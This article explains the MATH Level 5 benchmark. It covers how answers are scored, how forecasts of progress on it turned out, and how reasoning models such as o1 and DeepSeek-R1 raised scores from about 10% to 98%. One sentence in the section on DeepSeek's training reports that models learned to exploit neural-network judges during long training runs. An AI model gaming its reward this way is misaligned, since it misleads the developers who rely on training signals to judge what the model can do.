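# How reasoning models saturated the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark, 2024–2025

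## What the hardest MATH problems ask and how answers are scored

MATH Level 5 is a set of 1,324 competition mathematics problems that researchers use to test language models. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, got about 10% of them right when the research organisation Epoch AI tested it. By 2025, the best models were getting more than 90% right.

The hardest problems belong to MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Of these, 7,500 are for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems come from decades of American school contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, a harder exam for students who do well in the other two. Three of the seven subjects are stages of algebra (prealgebra, algebra and intermediate algebra), and the others are geometry,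 precalculus, number theory, and counting and probability. Each problem has a worked solution that ends in a single final answer, such as a number or a formula, inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. A program can find the boxed answer and compare it with a model's answer, so nobody has to read the solution. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so a model that handles only text can attempt geometry.

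Every problem also has a difficulty label from 1 to 5. The labels follow those of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a mathematics education company popular with contest students. The problems that people find easiest in a subject get a 1 and the hardest get a 5. As a rough guide, the first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often Level 1, and AIME questions are Level 5. But a label compares problems only within one subject. Prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a Level 5 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a precalculus problem with a lower label. (AoPS also rates whole competitions, and Epoch AI has used those ratings in other work. A 5 on that scale does not mean Level 5 in MATH.)

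Level 5 makes up a little over a quarter of the test problems. Scores on the full set, which covers all five levels, are normally higher because they include easier problems, so they are not comparable with Level 5 scores. Many developers instead report results on MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems that also covers all five levels. Vals AI, which tests models independently, ran its own version of MATH on a sample of the same size.

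The contests are public and many of the problems are on the AoPS website, so a model's training data may contain test problems, their solutions or close copies. Researchers call this contamination, and Epoch AI warns that it matters particularly for Level 5.

### A sample problem

Hendrycks and colleagues give this example without its difficulty label: What is the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions to x² + 2x = i? Here i is the square root of −1, and the real part of a complex number is the term without i, such as the 3 in 3 + 2i.

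The left side is almost a perfect square, so add 1 to both sides:

(x + 1)² = 1 + i

That leaves the square root of 1 + i to find. If complex numbers are points on a plane, 1 + i lies at a distance of √2 from the origin and at an angle of 45°. To take a square root, take the root of the distance and halve the angle. So x + 1 is either the number at distance ∜2 and angle 22.5°, or the negative of that number. Call its real part c:

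c = ∜2 · cos 22.5° ≈ 1.099

The two solutions then have real parts −1 + c and −1 − c, whose product is 1 − c². The half-angle formula, cos² 22.5° = (1 + cos 45°)/2, gives c² = (√2 + 1)/2. The answer is therefore

1 − (√2 + 1)/2 = (1 − √2)/2 ≈ −0.207

Nothing here goes beyond what a strong school student knows. The hard part is seeing that completing the square will help, then switching from algebra to angles, then remembering the right formula, all without a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted MATH, short for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, to test this ability to choose techniques and chain them together. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of what they call "plug-and-chug" exercises, such as dividing one nine- or ten-digit number by another, and language models could already do most of those.

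### What models and people scored in 2021

On MATH, the same kind of model failed almost completely, with full-set scores in the 2021 paper ranging from 3.0% to 6.9%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored highest, after extra training on a large collection of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% without that training, although its prompt included eight example problems with their answers. Making models larger seemed to help little. Among the GPT-2 models, fifteen times as many parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%. Extrapolating from this trend, the paper estimated that a score of 40% would require about 10³⁵ parameters.

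Problems that were harder for people were also harder for models. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 solved around 15% of Level 1 problems and around 4% of Level 5 problems.

Those scores come from asking for the final answer straight away. When Hendrycks and colleagues had the same GPT-2 model write out a full solution first, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, even though writing out the steps should help with a problem like the one above, which is hard to answer in one step. They hypothesize that mistakes snowball. Because a language model generates each new piece of text from all the text before it, an early mistake in the solution would lead to more.

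Another of their experiments fits this explanation only loosely. When they gave a smaller GPT-2 the human-written solution up to, but not including, the final answer, its accuracy rose from 6.4% to about 40%. The correct steps helped, but the model still missed more than half the problems, even though the answer is nearly explicit by that point in many solutions.

The paper suggested that written steps might start to help once models made fewer errors in them. These steps are now called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that many people used. A long chain of thought takes extra computation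 when the model answers, usually called test-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

To get a rough idea of what a good score would be, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random test problems to six university students, all in computer science, who had one hour and no calculator. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%). The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who got 18 (90%) had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and both of that student's mistakes were arithmetic errors.

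The 40% and 90% scores that people still quote as human benchmarks are only rough estimates. Four of the six participants had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. Each of the 20 problems was worth five percentage points, and chance in the choice of problems alone gives a score of 90% a standard error (the typical size of a random miss) of about seven points. Participants had one hour, or three minutes per problem, so the test measured speed as well as ability; the paper says that an expert with enough time should in theory reach 100%. The sample also mixed all five levels, and one problem was to find the number other than 15 whose square is 225. If the sample resembled the test set, only about five problems were Level 5, far too few to estimate a human score for that tier. The paper presents the exercise as a rough guide, and the results can't show that a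 model scoring 95% on Level 5 is better at these problems than an Olympiad medallist.

### How Epoch AI runs the test

Epoch AI (2024) opened a public hub for benchmark results on 27 November 2024. Its first two tests were MATH Level 5 and GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Developers already used MATH widely, but strong models could by then solve most of the easier problems. Epoch AI chose only the top tier partly because running all 5,000 problems would have cost more and given less information. It wrote that Level 5 was not yet saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.

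Level 5 is the hardest part of MATH, but Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a set of 45 problems from practice exams that imitate the AIME, is more difficult. AIME problems are Level 5, but so are the hardest problems in easy subjects, which makes the tier easier overall.

Every model gets the same prompt, which begins with instructions to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on its own last line after "ANSWER:". The prompt then gives the problem, repeats the instruction about the last line, and adds that the answer need not be boxed. It includes no worked examples. Because of the step-by-step instruction, even models from before o1 write a short chain of thought, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021, when models mostly gave only the answer.

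A model gets no points for a problem if its last line is not in the required form, even if its mathematics is good. This can matter a good deal for weaker models. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options would give 25%, and attributed the low score to poor formatting. Formatting errors may also partly explain some of the low early scores on MATH Level 5.

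When there is an answer line, three scorers check it. Suppose that the correct answer is 5/2 and a model writes 2.5.

- The first scorer compares the two as strings of characters, after some tidying that removes differences in how people type the same fraction. The strings 5/2 and 2.5 still differ, so the answer counts as wrong.
- The second uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. They are, and the answer counts as right.
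- The third is another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compares the model's answer with the correct one and judges whether they match. It should accept 2.5 as well, and probably also "two and a half", which an algebra program may not be able to read.

Epoch AI uses the grading model's verdict in its charts unless it notes otherwise. This avoids penalizing a model for its notation, but it relies on one language model to mark another. Errors can come from the grader or from the code around it. Epoch AI adapted its test from *MATH* in Inspect Evals, an open-source library that had to switch to another copy of the problems after AoPS sent a copyright notice. In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals changed the code that extracts the grader's final yes or no, to make it more robust. This does not mean that Epoch AI's scores were wrong, since it runs a modified version. A few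 marking errors per hundred answers would hardly matter when models score 50%, but they could hide the difference between models that score 95% and 97%.

A model's answers also vary between attempts because language models pick their words partly at random. Epoch AI therefore runs most models on all of Level 5 eight times, for more than 10,000 answers per model, and reports the average plus or minus one standard error. For a model that gets half the problems right in a single run, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Repeated runs reduce the part of this error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the part that comes from the choice of these 1,324 problems.

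### Right answers from wrong reasoning

None of the three scorers checks the working, so a faulty derivation that ends in the right answer earns the point. In an example from the 2021 paper, a and b are positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). Since ab = 8, the numerator equals (a − b)² + 16, and the fraction simplifies to (a − b) + 16/(a − b). Its minimum is 8, reached when a − b = 4. GPT-2 also answered 8, but its solution writes s for a + b, strings together inequalities that do not follow from one another, and ends by equating an expression in s to 8, although the problem does not fix the value of s.

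GPT-2 scored only 6.9% in total, so it can't have gained much from such luck. It is harder to know how often a strong model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Epoch AI lets readers inspect full transcripts for several of its other benchmarks but has withheld those for Level 5 because of copyright discussions, so outsiders cannot check the working. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly set contests, criticizes the usual mathematics benchmarks more broadly for not testing whether a model can write a proof. A high score on Level 5 is evidence that a model can find the answers to contest problems, but it doesn't show whether the model could justify them to a mathematician.

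## Forecasts of progress on MATH and how they fared

Forecasters nearly always predicted the full-set MATH score, not the Level 5 score. Most assumed the model would have no calculator and could not run code. Almost all guessed too low, some by a very wide margin.

### The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the dataset, made the first forecast. They estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, assuming log-linear scaling, in which every tenfold increase in a model's size adds the same number of points. Their estimate can be reconstructed from their GPT-2 results. The smallest model had 0.1 billion parameters and scored 5.4%, while the largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is roughly 10³⁵.

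Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy on MATH if the scaling trend continued. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹, so building such a model was impractical, and they argued that progress would need new algorithms. Clark (2021), in the newsletter *Import AI 240*, called MATH "unbeatable" and presented it as a task where scaling alone does not help.

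The estimate assumes that only model size changes, while the training data, the use of immediate answers, and the single attempt per problem stay the same. It also extrapolates across 26 orders of magnitude from models whose sizes span a 15-fold range. The same paper showed how much the training data could matter. After extra training on mathematics exercises, the smallest GPT-2 did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not been trained on them.

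### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of the MATH paper, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave a probability distribution for the best published MATH score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and the payment rule rewarded them for stating their real probabilities. The contest also covered three other benchmarks.

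When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought these were bold. He wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half the problems, and he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). The crowd had expected a score like that in mid-2025, and 50.3% was far out in the tail of its distribution for 2022.

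The date was apparently a coincidence. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the previous published record, so if Google had waited one more day, the first forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The forecasts for 2023 and 2024 would have failed anyway.

The crowd also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams (it forecast 57.1%; the actual score was 67.5%), but it overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

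### What changed with Minerva

Google's researchers started from PaLM, the company's general-purpose language model, and trained it further on web pages and scientific preprints full of mathematics. They kept the formulas, which software that collects web text often discards. The prompt included four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote a chain of thought before its answer. Finally, they used majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem many times, with some randomness, and its most common final answer counts. If the model gets a problem right in 20 of 64 attempts and the 44 wrong answers are spread over a dozen numbers, the right answer will probably win the vote, even though any single attempt would probably fail.

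Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of model, which makes it possible to see roughly how much each change contributed to the full-set score.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Mathematical training added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added about 17. Increasing model size had a smaller effect. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, and going from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised Minerva's single-attempt score by only six points.

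The table also shows why fitting a trend to the 2021 scores went so badly. A straight line through the smallest and largest PaLM models, drawn the way Hendrycks and colleagues drew theirs, reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters. The same line through Minerva's single-attempt scores reaches it at about 2 × 10¹². These fits are crude, partly because the largest Minerva was trained on much less of the mathematical data than the smaller ones. Still, the estimated parameter count changes by many orders of magnitude when the training changes, so the 2021 trend was very little use for predicting the scores of models trained in another way.

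The contribution of chain of thought is harder to isolate, since PaLM was also given the prompt with written solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same test to davinci-002, a general model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1% without Minerva's special training or any voting. That score was above the crowd's forecast for 2022 and just below its forecast for 2023, which hints at how much ability earlier tests had missed. In 2021, by contrast, writing out the steps had made GPT-2 worse.

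Leaked problems or lucky answers could also have produced a jump, so Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for both, using the 62-billion-parameter model. They searched the training web pages for 100 problems on which the model's votes agreed most strongly, and found none of them among the 250 closest matches. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. From reading solutions to 100 problems, they estimated that 8% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. At Level 5 the figure was 30%, though the sample included only 20 problems from that level. Neither leaks nor lucky answers come close to explaining a rise of more than 40 points.

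### Forecasts for 2023 and later

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the best score in 2026. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The record score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would have reached 85%. But scores on other benchmarks usually rose more slowly after the first big jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave a forecast of 71%.

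The group also listed possible improvements. Better ways of choosing among a model's answers looked most promising, because in 256 attempts the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced at least one correct and properly reasoned answer to an estimated 68% of the problems, far more than it solved by voting. More mathematical text, a better-trained base model and better prompts might each add a few points. This approach also gave a forecast of about 71%. He then adjusted this slightly towards the median of 74% on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and settled on 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

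The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. It came from majority voting, which OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used as a baseline. For their main method, the researchers had people label 800,000 individual steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4, then trained a second model on those labels to judge whole solutions. Picking the solution that this model rated highest gave 78.2%. However, some of the labelled solutions were to 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems. The researchers kept the other 500 for their evaluation (the sample now called MATH-500), but the forecasting rules barred any training on the test set, so Steinhardt counted only the baseline. This makes little difference to his record, because 78.2% would also have been well inside his range.

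His reasoning was less accurate than his forecast. He had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and he had not considered that the next record-setting model might have less specialised training than Minerva. Lightman and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva. The improvement he listed first, a better method than voting, did appear, but in the part of the paper that he had to exclude.

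Forecasts for later years were again too low. Four days after Minerva, Metaculus opened a yearly question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which drew 60 forecasters. That month their median forecast was 83% for mid-2024 and 88% for mid-2025. In December 2021, Barnett had asked on the same site for the best score by the start of 2025, which falls between those dates (*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, 2021). The answer was 94.8%, the score OpenAI had reported for o1. The final community forecast was 95%, but by then people could look up the result.

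The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the question to 169 people, a mix of domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts gave the MATH outcome a probability of 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%. The institute held the tournament from June to October 2022, and Minerva appeared during it. In the first round, superforecasters put the chance of a score above 55% in 2024 at 5%. They raised their forecasts later, and many of them had probably not heard of Minerva at first.

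| Forecaster | When | Target date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| Samotsvety | before Minerva | 2026 | about a 25% chance of more than 50.3% | at least 94.8% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% |
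| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2023 | 74% | 69.6% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| Tournament experts | June–Oct 2022 | 2024 | 80% | 94.8% at year end |

The later forecasts look much closer to the actual scores, but a forecast near the top of the scale has less room to be too low. A forecast of 88% implies 12 wrong answers in a hundred, and the best model gave about five.

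### Barnett's bet and the no-calculator rule

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the older Metaculus question, also had money at stake. In April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged people who thought that extremely dangerous AI might be only a few years away. It listed seven milestones, including a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one milestone was reached by the deadline. They offered up to $1,000 at even odds for a deadline of January 2026. For January 2030, anyone betting against them had to risk three dollars to win one. Two people accepted the offer.

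After Minerva, Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 version and 25% for the 2030 version. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he downloaded the problems he found many of them routine, including some simple enough for Wolfram Alpha. He later estimated that about 80% were plug-and-chug exercises, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that standard school methods do not solve most of the dataset. At the time, he mainly concluded that MATH was easy, and he moved his general AI forecasts by only a few years. One of his opponents agreed that existing models had been more capable than people realised, but thought this was a good reason to expect faster progress.

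Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Both conceded before a model had passed 90% on MATH, a milestone that could not have decided the bet by itself.

The no-calculator condition mattered. In August 2023, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Ordinary GPT-4 scored 42.2%, and the version with code scored 69.7% without any special prompting. The rest of the gain came from telling the model to check each answer with more code and try again if the check failed, and from a vote that gave more weight to answers that had passed. Scores rose with more frequent code use at every difficulty level, most clearly on the harder problems.

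One reason to exclude code is that the contests behind many MATH problems forbid calculators, and the students who tried the test in 2021 worked by hand. Code can also remove the reasoning a problem is meant to test. Barnett and Besiroglu quote Hendrycks as saying that with code "cleverness is rarely needed". For example, one line of Python finds that 7²⁰²³ leaves a remainder of 343 when divided by 1,000. Someone working by hand has to notice that 7⁴ is 2,401, deduce that 7²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, and then see that the answer is the remainder of 7³. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short script can sometimes try them all.

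Some readers questioned the rule. One reader of the bet pointed out that any really capable AI system could use a calculator anyway. Another asked why the 84.3% did not count on Metaculus, since nothing in the text of the question seemed to forbid it. One of the dataset's creators replied that they had set the restriction in early 2022 but might have left it out of that question. The 84.3% is the more useful number for someone who wants to know when software could answer these problems by any means, but it isn't what most of the forecasters were trying to predict.

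### Errors about timing and errors about method

The platform's constraints and weak financial incentives only partly explain why the Hypermind forecasters guessed low. The platform limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which would have made their forecasts look more confident than they were, and the money averaged only about $20 per person for each question. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Samotsvety, which had no such limit and was paid well, also guessed low.

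Hardly anyone had tried the test by mid-2021. The published scores came mainly from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and none used majority voting. This lack of evidence is a better defence of the forecasts, but it was also a reason to be very uncertain, and the forecasters were not uncertain enough. They also had a precedent for rapid progress in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The person who pointed this out after Minerva admitted that it was easier to see in hindsight.

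The crowd's forecast was about three years too late. It predicted 52% in mid-2025, but Minerva scored within two points of that in mid-2022. Forecasters who had seen Minerva's result predicted the following year's progress much more accurately, but their task was easier because they had a recent result to start from and were forecasting only 12 months ahead.

Whether a forecast was right about method is a separate question from whether it was right about timing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date, but they were right that bigger models alone would not be a practical route to 40%. It is debatable whether what worked instead was the algorithmic progress they had called for. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting only became established in 2022, but neither requires a new kind of model. Steinhardt was close on the 2023 score and named several of the methods that helped. His list of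 possible improvements included better prompts and models that check solutions, but not using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length, as OpenAI later did with o1.

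## How scores on the hardest tier rose, 2023–2025

Scores on MATH Level 5 were already climbing quickly before the first reasoning models came out. When Epoch AI opened its benchmark hub in November 2024, it published Level 5 scores for more than 40 models going back to mid-2023. The table lists a selection of them in order of release. "Conventional" here means any model that is not a reasoning model.

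| Model | Developer | Release | Type | Level 5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 2023 | conventional | 21% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | conventional | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Nov 2023 | conventional | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | Google | Feb 2024 | conventional | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | conventional | 34% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | conventional | 48% |
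| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | conventional | 45% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Sept 2024 | reasoning | 68% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sept 2024 | reasoning | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Sept 2024 | conventional | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | Google | Sept 2024 | conventional | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Anthropic | Oct 2024 | conventional | 53% |

The scores of OpenAI's conventional models rose from 21% to 48% in eleven months. Google's rose faster. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 31 points between February and September 2024, and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 23% to 58% between May and September. Both models kept their names throughout, and the scores alone can't show what Google changed.

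On this test, o1-preview scored only one point higher than the new Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems. The evidence in the first release that reasoning models were a clear improvement comes from o1-mini, which scored 14 points higher than the best conventional model.

Later scores belong to a separate series because Epoch AI rebuilt its testing system in February 2025. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced the change but did not compare old and new scores. GPT-4o's scores barely changed. Its May and August 2024 versions scored 48% and 47% in the first release, and Epoch AI later reported about 49% for both. But reasoning models write much longer answers, so a change in length limits or in how the software finds the final answer could affect their scores more. The 68% for o1-preview and 81%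 for o1-mini can therefore be safely compared only with other scores from the first release.

By the second half of 2025, the top models scored in the high 90s. A third-party copy of Epoch AI's data lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 98.1% and the smaller GPT-5 mini at 97.9%.

If we ignore the break between the two series, the best score rose from 21% (GPT-4) to 98% (GPT-5). Conventional models had gained 46 of those 77 points by September 2024, but reasoning models made the larger proportional cut in errors. Conventional models reduced the share of wrong answers from 79% to 33%, a cut of more than half, and reasoning models then reduced it to about 2%, a cut of more than 90%.

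### How a reasoning model is trained

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought, and o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in much more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model that had so far learned only to continue text. They then trained it on problems with checkable answers. One training step works like this:

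1. The model receives 32 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. For mathematics problems, a program compares the final answer in each attempt with the correct one. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A smaller matter is the format: the model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places.
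3. The program works out how each attempt did relative to the other 15. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Two limits in the formula stop the model from changing too much at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, ignoring the format reward. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If 12 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of only about 0.58, because success on that problem is already common. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

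This kind of training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained ten smaller models in a similar way and found that the difficulty of the training problems was critical. Some of the weaker models trained on primary-school word problems and Level 1 problems from MATH, while most of the stronger ones trained on problems from Levels 3 to 5.

Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. Guo and colleagues also did not use a second neural network as a judge, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. A simple answer check is harder to exploit, although it still rewards a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. The method suits competition mathematics because a program can check the boxed answers in training attempts, as it does on the MATH test.

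### What changed during training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that Guo and colleagues trained this way, improved from about 55% to about 90% accuracy on Level 5 problems over 10,400 training steps. On Levels 1 to 3, it reached 90–95% early and stayed there. These figures come from a 500-problem sample with only about 130 Level 5 problems, so they could easily be a few points off.

The model's answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model was discovering new ways to reason. But at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped after that, so the higher limit probably explains some of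 the change.

One of their examples shows why rechecking a solution helps. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. The model squares both sides twice to remove the square roots, which leaves a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

That is a sensible place to stop. Take a = 3. The fourth-degree equation is

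x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0

and its four solutions are 1, −2 and (1 ± √13)/2, which add up to 0. But squaring can create false solutions, and only x = 1 satisfies the original equation, so the correct sum is 1. Someone who did all the algebra perfectly and never looked back would get the wrong answer. A model that rereads and corrects its work can sometimes stop the snowballing of mistakes that Hendrycks and colleagues suspected in GPT-2.

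After training, the model answers each question by writing one long chain of thought, with no answer key or reward. It often tries a second method or checks its result before answering. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of problems in a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

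R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers and added a reward for staying in one language. They put the computing cost of training both models at $294,000, not counting the base model.

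### What MATH-500 scores imply about Level 5

OpenAI reported MATH scores of 94.8% for o1, 85.5% for o1-preview and 60.3% for GPT-4o. The results table does not identify the sample, but according to the notes to *simple evals*, OpenAI's collection of testing code, the company uses MATH-500 for o1 and newer models. DeepSeek also used MATH-500, and R1 scored 97.3%.

The baselines are less certain. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 74.6%, 14 points above OpenAI's figure, perhaps because the two companies used different versions or prompts. o1 leads GPT-4o by more than 34 points in OpenAI's numbers, but by about 22 in DeepSeek's table, which lists the December 2024 version of o1 at 96.4%. DeepSeek's own conventional model, V3, scored 90.2%, which makes R1's improvement look small. But Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1-style model, so V3 already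 had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

Although these scores cover all five levels, they limit how badly a model can have done on Level 5, which makes up 26.5% of the test problems. A model that scores 94.8% overall gets 5.2% of the problems wrong. The worst case for Level 5 is that every one of those mistakes is a Level 5 problem. Then the model misses 5.2/26.5, or just under 20%, of that level and still gets about 80% right. If S is the overall score and L the Level 5 score, both as fractions,

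L ≥ 1 − (1 − S)/0.265

MATH-500 is a random sample of the test set, so it should have about the same share of Level 5 problems. The next table applies the formula to several reasoning models. The score for o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, comes from a copy of OpenAI's results on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The score for GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, comes from Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*.

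| Model | MATH-500 score | Minimum Level 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 45% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 62% |
| o1 (September 2024 report) | 94.8% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 95.9% | 85% |
| o1 (December 2024 version) | 96.4% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 97.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 98% |

The true score is usually above the minimum, because models also make mistakes on easier problems. R1-Zero, for example, got about 90% of Level 5 right, five percentage points above its minimum. The formula is of little use for weaker models. GPT-4o's 60.3% gives no minimum, because the model made more mistakes than there are Level 5 problems.

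In its first release, Epoch AI reported a surprisingly low 68% for o1-preview on Level 5. By the same arithmetic, a model with that score and 85.5% overall must have scored about 92% on the other four levels. That is plausible, so the two results can both be right.

For GPT-5 the minimum is 97.7% before rounding, which is consistent with the 98.1% in the copied Epoch AI data. But Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists GPT-5 at 96.0%, and the formula then gives a minimum of 85%, so the bound depends on which test run is used. The bound also covers only the Level 5 problems in the MATH-500 sample, and Epoch AI's set is about ten times larger. Some developers keep MATH-500 out of their training data but train on other MATH test problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, for instance, included 4,000 of them in its training set, so a high MATH-500 score and a high score on Epoch AI's set can have different causes.

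### Open and closed models

In Epoch AI's results, the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, widened after July 2024. That month, the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was three points behind GPT-4o. Two months later, o1-mini was 23 points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's first release. The full o1 then beat Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 by 29 points.

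In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. It scored within two points of o3-mini, then the best model on Level 5. A large gap, mostly between developers with a reasoning model and those without one, had lasted about four months. The two-point difference may make the models look closer than they were, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, on other tests, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 20 months.

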